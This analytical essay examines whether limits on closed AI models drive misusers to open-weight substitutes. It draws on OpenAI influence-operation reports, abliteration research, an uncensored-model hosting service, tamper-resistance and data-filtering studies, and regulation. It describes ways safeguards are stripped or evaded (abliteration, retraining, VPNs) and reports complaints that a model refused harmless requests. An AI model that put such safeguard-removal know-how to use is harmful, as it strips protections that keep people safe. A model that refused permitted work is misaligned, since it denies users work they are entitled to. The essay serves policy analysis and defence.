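Many other operations kept using ChatGPT even though they had access to the same free models. OpenAI has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since it began publishing threat reports in early 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*.

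The network in that headline promoted a self-described expert community, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced in August that the company had banned the network's accounts. OpenAI blocks access from Russia, so the operators used VPNs to disguise their location. They asked ChatGPT for posts and replies that would send readers to the institute's website, and for help removing phrases that might mark them as Russian speakers. OpenAI sampled 36 of the website's articles and found that 34 were copies of real academics' work, some under the wrong name. Tom's Hardware reports that few people saw the posts, and that OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of category 3.

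In October 2026 OpenAI reported on two more operations. One, an Iranian operation, invented seven Western journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The operators used ChatGPT to refine the articles and draft the emails pitching them to editors, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

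The other was Russian and had a much greater effect. It ran a fake think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, whose local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing who they were working for. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that these employees seem to have produced most of the center's original content. The operators used AI mainly to write internal reports, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation category 5, its first at that level, because it had probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. Some of the operators' other claims are doubtful, since CNA reports that they asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for.

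| Operation | Models | Main use of AI | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop, 2025 | Self-hosted, uncensored Llama 3 (very likely) | Rewriting news to fill websites | Usually 3 or 4 |
| Fake Israeli institute, 2026 | ChatGPT | Promotional posts | Low 3 |
| Fake Western journalists, 2026 | ChatGPT | Editing articles and pitches | 4 |
| Latin American think tank, 2026 | ChatGPT | Internal reports | 5 |

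Recorded Future rated the first operation and OpenAI the others, so the categories are only roughly comparable. But an operation's reach doesn't seem to depend much on which model it uses. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, reaches a similar conclusion from a single operation. Some of the operation's AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the main difference was the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

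These cases suggest that many misusers prefer a closed product when it will help them. The Russian operators set up VPNs to reach ChatGPT, though they could have downloaded an open model without one. In the same report, OpenAI also describes a Cambodian romance scam in which some workers told ChatGPT what they did, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. People this careless about their own accounts seem unlikely to go to much trouble for a private model.

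But the cases are weak evidence of what people do after a refusal, because most of these requests gave a model no reason to refuse. Many honest people also want their English polished or a report edited. A limit on the views ChatGPT will express would hardly have affected the Burke Institute's operators, who took their articles from real academics. OpenAI caught them by looking at whole accounts.

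### One refusal and what followed

The February report does include a case in which ChatGPT refused to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user, who had links to Chinese law enforcement, later had ChatGPT edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". These reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

This is about as close as the public evidence comes to showing substitution. The refusal didn't stop the campaign. The reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which also ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own machines. An organisation of that size could have planned the campaign with another model or with none, so the case doesn't show that an open model replaced ChatGPT. It also doesn't show whether the refusal made the campaign less effective.

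After the refusal, the user kept bringing other work to ChatGPT, which showed OpenAI the whole programme and let investigators find matching activity online. If ChatGPT had been so restrictive that the user left for good, the campaign would probably have gone ahead anyway, and OpenAI would have known much less about it. A closed developer therefore benefits somewhat from serving people it would rather not serve, as long as it monitors their accounts and eventually acts.

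This case doesn't fit neatly into a simple calculation of friction, because the user switched for one task and stayed for the others. That seems to be common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that threat actors increasingly use several models. In one example, an operation that was probably Russian returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption and used it to write prompts that seemed to be meant for other companies' video models. So even a ban doesn't necessarily make people switch to an open model, since some open a new account instead.

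### Extremists and criminals

There is much less evidence about extremists, and nearly all of it is anecdotal. WXXI News, citing the non-profit Counter Extremism Project, reported that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI. People in such chat rooms have reasons to exaggerate, and the report doesn't identify the model or indicate whether its answers were any good.

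A slightly better anecdote from the same report concerns the would-be scam caller who asked a cybercrime forum for ways around a model's guardrails. A reply recommended Weidmann's refusal-removal tool. This is one way someone who only wanted a trick for a closed model might learn about modified open models. Nobody knows whether he tried the tool.

Some attackers don't need a modified model, because a popular chatbot has already helped them. WXXI News notes that people have planned mass violence with mainstream chatbots despite their guardrails. The Combating Terrorism Center article gives more detail on the incidents Tech Against Terrorism has recorded in which AI helped with a real plot or attack. These incidents involve at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The figures don't separate closed models from altered ones, or show that the deaths would have been prevented without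 AI.

### How far behind the substitute is

People who switch may lose more on tasks harder than rewriting the news. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Earlier estimates ranged from about six months to just under a year, so Epoch's figure is below all of them and the Institute's range overlaps only with the lowest.

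A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. The Combating Terrorism Center describes a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, shortly before its developer published the weights in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. An attacker who needs all 32 steps would have good reason to prefer the American systems if they didn't refuse. He could still try the attack with K3 without removing its refusals, because its guardrails didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws.

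These estimates describe the best open models, which most people can't run at home. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 350 times as many as the model CopyCop seems to use. People with ordinary computers have to use a much smaller or heavily compressed model, so they are further behind than the estimates suggest. Renting computing power solves this problem, but it costs money and usually leaves a record with the provider.

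Hadley writes in the Combating Terrorism Center article that abliteration is uncertain to work on the largest models and often makes them perform worse, although researchers have managed it on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. So someone who wants a powerful model without refusals, on hardware nobody else controls, may have to give up some capability or privacy, or spend a lot of money.

### Side effects on a model's judgment

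Performance tests might miss other changes. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested for side effects with a task that gave the models nothing to refuse. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and had to bet on whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. Nobody can reliably predict weekly price movements, so a consistent difference between two models reflects their inclinations more than their skill.

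Fafuła compared Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with abliterated versions that one maker had produced. All four models read the same analysts' briefs and the same debate about each share. With 60 shares, 18 weeks and five attempts at each bet, every model made 5,400 decisions, for a total of 21,600. Besides placing the bet, a model had to say how confident it was and give one argument against its own decision. The table shows how each abliterated version differed from its original:

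| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the argument against itself | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of uncertainty, per 100 words of that argument | −0.95 | −2.17 |

Both edited models were more optimistic than the originals. If an original had bet on 50 of 100 shares rising, a shift like Gemma's would raise that to 62. Both versions were tested on the same market and the gap also appeared in falling weeks, so the market's rise over most of the 18 weeks can't explain it. The optimism didn't make the edited models better investors. On the largest companies, the edited Gemma gained an average of 0.57% in rising weeks and lost 0.61% in falling ones, while the original stayed close to zero in both.

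The original models never refused to place a bet, so the edit can't have revealed an opinion that refusals had hidden. It changed something else, making Qwen clearly more confident and Gemma very slightly less confident.

The optimism result is the most reliable of these because Fafuła registered the prediction before collecting the data. Another registered prediction, about very low confidence, failed. The effects come from one task in Polish, and the same maker did all the edits. Fafuła concedes that the optimism may be part of a broader tendency to be positive or agreeable. Ko's study of Taiwan's status supports that reading, because abliteration made one of his models more likely to answer yes to statements that contradicted each other.

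These changes hardly matter to someone who wants a propaganda article, but they might matter to someone planning an attack. A model that underrates what could go wrong gives worse advice, which should reduce the harm done by people who switch. But it could be more dangerous when the user is still wavering. Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR about the "bubbly persona" of some abliterated models, which praised a user's plan to build a bomb, WXXI News reports. His observation is an anecdote, and an optimistic bet on a Polish share is very different from praise for a bomb plot, but both suggest that modified models are less likely to talk users out of their plans.

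All four models in the study returned every decision in the required JSON format. Removing refusals therefore doesn't have to ruin a model's ability to follow a format. The models Fafuła used were newer than CopyCop's, more than three times as large, and uncompressed, so CopyCop's trouble with formats may come from a small, old model or a careless set-up.

The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated prompt-formatting file, which garbled the model's instructions in the first run. Fafuła noticed only after checking the prompts token by token, then discarded the run and repeated it with the original file. Most people who download a modified model won't check so closely, so they may easily end up with a faulty set-up and worse results than the careful comparison suggests.

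### Does propaganda need a better model?

A chatbot that argues with voters one at a time might benefit from a more capable model than CopyCop needs for its filler articles, but 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that training matters more than size. They paired a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters with a second model that predicted how persuasive each of several possible replies would be, and the system sent the one it rated highest. With this help, the small model was about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

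That model is the same size and from the same family as the one CopyCop seems to use. But CopyCop couldn't get the same result just by downloading an uncensored copy, because abliterating a model removes its refusals but doesn't train it to persuade. To train the model that picked the replies, Hackenburg and colleagues used thousands of conversations in which people reported their opinions before and afterwards. A state agency could collect such data, though it would take money and some competence. CopyCop may not have much competence, since it leaves the model's notes in its articles.

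The experiments also measured attentive, paid participants who had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas propagandists first have to get people to listen. In the operations that OpenAI and Recorded Future describe, the hard part was getting attention and looking credible, and people did most of that work by forging documents, recruiting staff or building up popular accounts. A better model doesn't help much with those tasks.

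Closed models could regain an advantage if newer ones prove much more persuasive in conversation than small models can be. On present evidence, a propagandist loses little by switching to a modified open model, either because the text is easy to write or because he can make up the difference with training. This supports the substitution argument for organised propaganda, but it doesn't show that most propagandists have switched. The table of operations suggests that some very effective ones haven't felt the need.

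### Renting a model without refusals

People who want an uncensored model no longer have to run a small one at home or go to the trouble of renting servers. In September 2026 Abliteration.ai, a start-up in Palo Alto, released a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, with the refusals removed. Customers use it through a web browser or an API, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The company presents it as a tool for security work. One of its founders says defenders need to imitate attackers to move quickly, and some security firms find such models useful.

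The company's pitch also depends on the complaint that closed models refuse too much. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company seems to be aiming at developers annoyed by mainstream safeguards, especially Anthropic's. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about security and biology. The fact that a business sells to these people is some evidence that refusals create demand for uncensored models, though neither article reports how many customers it has or what they used before.

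A service like this changes both quantities in the friction dispute. More people can switch, because they need no hardware or skill, and they get a large, recent model instead of one that fits on a laptop. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, 30% of refused misusers give up, 50% switch, 20% get past the limit, and the substitute does 80% as much harm, so the limit prevents 40% of the harm. If a hosted service leads a third of those who would have given up to switch instead, and the substitute now does 90% as much harm, the remaining harm is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, so the limit prevents only 26%.

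The company says on its website that the original model's abilities "carry over unchanged", which is a stronger claim than the evidence on other models supports. Fafuła found that two edited models followed instructions about as well as their originals but made different decisions, and Hadley reports that editing very large models often damages them. Nobody seems to have tested the company's model independently.

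A hosted service also brings back an operator who can see requests, keep logs, close accounts and comply with court orders. Someone who left ChatGPT to avoid being watched gains nothing by opening an account with another American company. A GRU-funded network would care a great deal about this, but the user who wanted a speech praising the armed movement may not, and she now needs only a browser.

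Abliteration.ai, which advertises AI that "doesn't say no," already uses some of this control. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Business customers can add their own moderation layer, and the company says it is working on ways to prevent violence. SC Media reports that, as of September, the company had no robust way to check who its customers were, although it sells the product as a tool for defenders.

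The next such service may be less willing to cooperate. In the Combating Terrorism Center article, Hadley worries that a powerful stripped model could run on servers in a permissive country, open to anyone with an account. Misusers would then have most of the capability of a large model with most of the privacy of a small one. He recommends that companies that run models for others check customers who use stripped ones at scale. This would work for firms that want to stay on good terms with the authorities, and would at least make other firms easier to identify.

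### Why nobody can count the people who switch

Each of these sources is incomplete. OpenAI's reports cover people who used ChatGPT, so they can't show how many others never used it or left undetected. Comparing CopyCop with OpenAI's 40 or more networks doesn't show that only one operation in 40 switches, because most of those networks probably never had a refusal that mattered to them, and a network that runs its own model doesn't appear in any AI company's logs.

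CopyCop came to light partly through carelessness. The evidence about its models comes from mistakes in its articles, a login page on the open internet, and an operator who talked about his methods in public and let a television crew film his script. A quieter operator who proofread the articles would have left almost none of this evidence. Researchers could still have found the websites, but would have had to guess which model wrote the text.

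Police and court records have a different bias. They become public months or years after the conduct, and only when somebody is caught and charged. An investigator can get a ChatGPT history from OpenAI, but one who seizes a laptop may find a model on it and have no company to ask for conversations the owner never saved. Cases with closed models will therefore tend to look more common than they are.

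Researchers could learn more by watching what an operation does after OpenAI closes its accounts. Its websites and social media posts often stay visible, so researchers could record whether the output stops, for how long, and whether its style or mistakes change when it resumes. A long gap would suggest that the operators depended on ChatGPT, and a quick return with different mistakes would suggest that they had another model ready. OpenAI could share the exact date of each ban, along with samples of the text the operation had generated with ChatGPT, for comparison.

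Companies that sell access to uncensored models could provide the most direct figures on who switches, because they can see what their customers ask for and could ask new ones whether another model had refused the same request. But it is in their commercial interest to publish the results only if most of these customers turn out to be frustrated security researchers.

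## Whether limits can be made to hold after weights are released

CopyCop and Abliteration.ai both rely on how easily people can strip refusals from open-weight models. The substitution argument depends on this remaining true. If developers could publish models whose limits held after release, the substitutes would be less useful to people who want to misuse them, and limits on closed models would prevent more harm.

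Developers have two main ways to try to make limits hold after they release a model's weights. They can train the finished model so that its safeguards resist later changes, or they can leave dangerous material out of the pretraining text, so that the model lacks dangerous knowledge even if someone removes its refusals.

### Safeguards that resist retraining

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to decline requests it could fulfil. Tamper-resistant training tries to make the ability itself hard to recover. For example, a developer can simulate an attacker's retraining and keep adjusting the weights until the simulated attack stops working. Other methods try to scramble the model's internal processing of a dangerous topic.

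The results so far are weak. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that papers on these defences often report that they withstand hostile retraining on thousands of examples. When other researchers test them, the best last only several hundred steps, each of which is one small update to the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them laborious. So far, the defences add little friction, since even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

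Releasing newer models doesn't seem to be enough to solve the problem either. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that refusals were not uniformly harder to remove from the newer ones.

### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

Filtering the pretraining text has worked better. For the main study in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from unfiltered text, and others learned from text filtered to remove documents on dangerous biology. A keyword search flagged any document with at least two terms from a blocklist. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, which was 8% to 9% of the total. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a small AI classifier to keep flagged documents that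 it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The researchers used a public multiple-choice test on related but fairly harmless biology, rather than testing for real weapons knowledge. A model could score 46% on it by always picking the longest of the four answers. They therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

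O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing biology. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards could withstand. They also withstood harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles, which quickly weakened the post-training safeguards in the same study. Resistance to harmless retraining is useful for open models because many people who retrain them don't intend to make them dangerous.

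Even 10,000 steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. The researchers expect the shortage of good training text to be the bigger obstacle. They point out that the biology test and its accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to create, and that genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering protects a model best where the missing knowledge is rare and takes an expert to write down.

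The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they answered questions well when the researchers gave them a relevant scientific abstract. Adding a post-training safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text together. However, someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may not add much.

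A finer filter may work better still. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. Their models (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters) were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the study used medicine as a stand-in. The largest filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

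The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, and the extra effort needed to restore that knowledge is much smaller. Rathi and Radford found that restoring it took about 13 times as much retraining text as undoing a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. So *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) seems to overstate their result when it cites their work as showing that filtering takes "orders of magnitude" more computing power to undo.

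None of these models was close to the frontier, and filtering may be harder to get right in a large commercial model. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as effective against some capabilities but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the data. In some fields it is also unclear what to remove. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures. For example, the Hugging Face staff investigating a break-in would have had little use for a model that had never encountered an exploit.

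*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that could ease both problems. During training, the developer steers the unwanted knowledge into a small set of parameters, which it can delete before release. Once this has begun, knowledge from passages the developer failed to label tends to end up in the same parameters, so labelling mistakes do less damage. As the protein paper notes, the developer also gets two models, one without the knowledge and one with it, and could reserve the second for trusted users.

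This weakens the substitution argument for weapons, because a future open model with its refusals removed might also lack the knowledge to help. It doesn't affect the open models people have already downloaded, but these will fall further behind newer ones, and anyone who needs a recent model for misuse would have to put the missing knowledge back.

### Why a viewpoint is harder to leave out

Researchers who filtered toxic text out of training data got much worse results than those who filtered out biology, and some of their models were easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered models. To explain the difference, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities. Knowledge of a laboratory technique is precise and comes from a small share of documents. A propensity, such as being toxic or "aligning with a particular set of principles", requires no precise knowledge,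 so a model can pick it up from almost any text. They offer this explanation as speculation, but a political outlook seems to be a propensity in their sense.

The distinction may not be so sharp. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards against harmful propensities as well as capabilities. But it is easier to make a model less inclined to do something unprompted than to make it unable to do it when someone insists, and a limit on ideological range requires making it unable.

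It is fairly safe to infer that a developer can't remove a viewpoint without making the model ignorant of politics, though none of these works makes that claim. The case against an immigration bill, for example, appears in news reports, court rulings, history books and the speeches of the bill's supporters, who repeat it to answer it. A filter strict enough to remove the case would leave a model that couldn't summarise the debate or recognise the argument in propaganda, which a content moderator might need it to do.

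Restoring a viewpoint is also much easier than restoring knowledge of biology. Political parties publish their positions for free, so writing them down doesn't take $200,000 and a team of experts. Two hundred answers about economics shifted GPT-4.1's politics, and four sentences in a prompt reversed an abliterated Qwen's position on Taiwan. Filtered models can still use text supplied in the prompt, and this weakness is therefore far more serious for viewpoints than for biology. To get dangerous biology out of such a model, a user must first find the right paper, whereas someone who wants a partisan speech can state the position in the request.

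Ball and Hackemann, however, argue that AI classifiers can filter out viewpoints as well as particular facts, though this takes more skill than keyword filtering does. Their evidence is again from China, where companies filter out text that conflicts with "core socialist values" and the Communist Party's newspaper has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training. That shows an effort to filter viewpoints, but not that the resulting models can't express them. DeepSeek's R1 still contained a good deal of information about subjects it refused to discuss.

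Filtering can probably tilt a model's default stance, though. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) finds that models' political behaviour correlates highly with their training text. It recommends that developers document the political make-up of that text instead of trying to balance it, because neutrality "might be an unreachable goal". *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that a model cannot avoid taking some kind of position on any political topic. If so, whoever designs a political filter has to take sides too.

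The armed movement is a useful test case because it has both techniques and views. A developer could leave its bomb-making manuals out of the pretraining text, and people would find it fairly hard to add that knowledge back to the model. But every serious account of the conflict includes the movement's grievances and slogans, so an open model trained on those accounts could still write the speech praising the movement.

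### Licences and hosting platforms

A developer that can't build a lasting limit into the weights can still forbid certain uses in the licence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, doubt that this offers much practical security. They cite Meta, whose licence explicitly prohibited military use but whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. A licence can influence a company with a legal department and a reputation to protect, but a covert network run from Moscow has little reason to comply with it.

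Hosting platforms have more control, because most people get their models from a few sites. WXXI News, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report*, notes that platforms such as Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. But Casper and colleagues point out that platforms struggle to find the models that break their rules, because models are numerous and varied in design, and new ones keep arriving. Methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights could help catch a banned model under a new name.

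However, knowing which model another was derived from doesn't tell a host what it will be used for. The same abliterated model might help a police trainer simulate an attack and help someone else plan one. Taking a model down also leaves the copies that other people have made. Hosting rules therefore mostly make these models harder for casual users to get.

### What the EU asks of people who modify models

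The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. According to the law firm Freshfields, fixed thresholds apply if the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful ones.

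Almost nobody who removes refusals does anywhere near this much retraining. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* was heavy by the field's standards, yet it used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the models' original training. Abliteration involves no retraining.

According to *General-purpose AI models*, a page by another law firm, CMS, the core question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third compute threshold is a rule of thumb. The Commission could perhaps argue that removing the refusals from a very powerful model raises its systemic risk, however little compute the edit took. But the Commission's FAQ presents the high threshold as a way to avoid burdening ordinary modifications.

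Most people who cross the threshold have light duties. They must provide documentation, a summary of the training data and a copyright policy, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that these need only cover the modification. But someone who modifies a systemic-risk model must meet every obligation for such models, including notifying the Commission.

The Act also gives many developers a reason to let others modify their models. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that open-source models can be exempt from some duties if their licences allow people to use, modify and distribute them without commercial restrictions, though systemic-risk models can't qualify. A developer that forbade modification would presumably lose the exemption.

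### What US lawmakers have proposed

In late April 2026, researchers from NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the House of Representatives. WXXI News quotes one of them, the Tennessee Republican Andy Ogles, who was frightened by "how readily available" such software was. House members put forward three broader proposals over the next three months:

- In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The table of contents, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), includes a report on the security of model weights, data centres and open source. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* adds that the draft would bar states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years.
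- In July, the same two members introduced part of the draft as a bill. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
- Also in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous.

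These proposals mainly concern large developers. As described, none would stop someone from altering a model at home, and the Great American AI Act would require only a report on open-source security. Its bar on state laws might even prevent a state from acting, if courts decided that removing refusals counts as developing a model.

A kill switch would do little about weights that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with a case from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and returned every user to the old version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected model but could not have recalled the faulty one.

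### Deciding what to release

Since nobody can recall published weights, several researchers want developers to take more care before publishing them. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, in which a developer opens a model only as far as the developer has shown is safe. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, as they now apply for access to medical databases such as the UK Biobank. Others could work with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't expose the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier. Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds.

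Casper and colleagues discuss stages of release more than permanent tiers. A developer might begin with a small group of testers and widen access while it watches for problems. It could also split the model, with users running one part on their own machines and the rest staying on the developer's servers. Splitting slows the model down, and attackers might reconstruct the missing part. Encrypting the weights is further from practical use, because current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, a small fraction of the number in CopyCop's models.

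The main weakness of any such scheme is that the public can get whatever the least careful developer releases. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra tests. The company retrained the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. People have since made hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss. One company's caution therefore achieves little unless its rivals adopt the same standard, and the leading open developers are in several countries.

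Tiers, like delay, do little to limit ideological range, because open models can already write a competent partisan speech.

### When the reason is the viewpoint

Some people will want to restrict modified models for the views the models express. A platform might ban a model trained to deny the Holocaust, or a government might outlaw one that praises a banned movement. The objection is that this is censorship, which Ball and Hackemann take to mean a system in which an authority limits the ideas people may express.

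A ban that never mentions opinions can have the same effect. In China, a law against removing a developer's safeguards would protect the training that stops a model from discussing Tiananmen, and would make R1 1776 illegal. Such a law protects whatever the developer chose to restrict, and developers choose under pressure from governments. Ball and Hackemann list reports of political intervention in AI models in countries including Vietnam, Russia, Belarus and Iran, and of pressure from the Trump administration on American companies to drop instructions about diversity. In the libertarian view they describe, jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like VPNs for people behind a national firewall. This argument is stronger for altered open models, which no company can patch.

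Defenders of restrictions can reply that a rule can cover help with weapons, sexual images of children, fraud, or bots that pose as people to thousands of voters, and apply equally to the left and the right without mentioning anyone's views. They can add that a platform that declines to host a neo-Nazi model is exercising its own freedom, and that the model's maker can go elsewhere.

The first part of the reply is convincing, but it works by giving up viewpoint as a ground for restriction. The second part depends on people having somewhere else to go. It is weaker for Hugging Face, where most people look for models, than for a small site, and it doesn't help a government at all. Ball and Hackemann think that the US Constitution would probably prevent the government from ordering AI companies to censor, and that the First Amendment might partly protect a company that slants its own model.

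A country that wants to act against the speech praising the armed movement can do so more directly by applying its incitement laws to the person who delivers it, whichever model wrote it.
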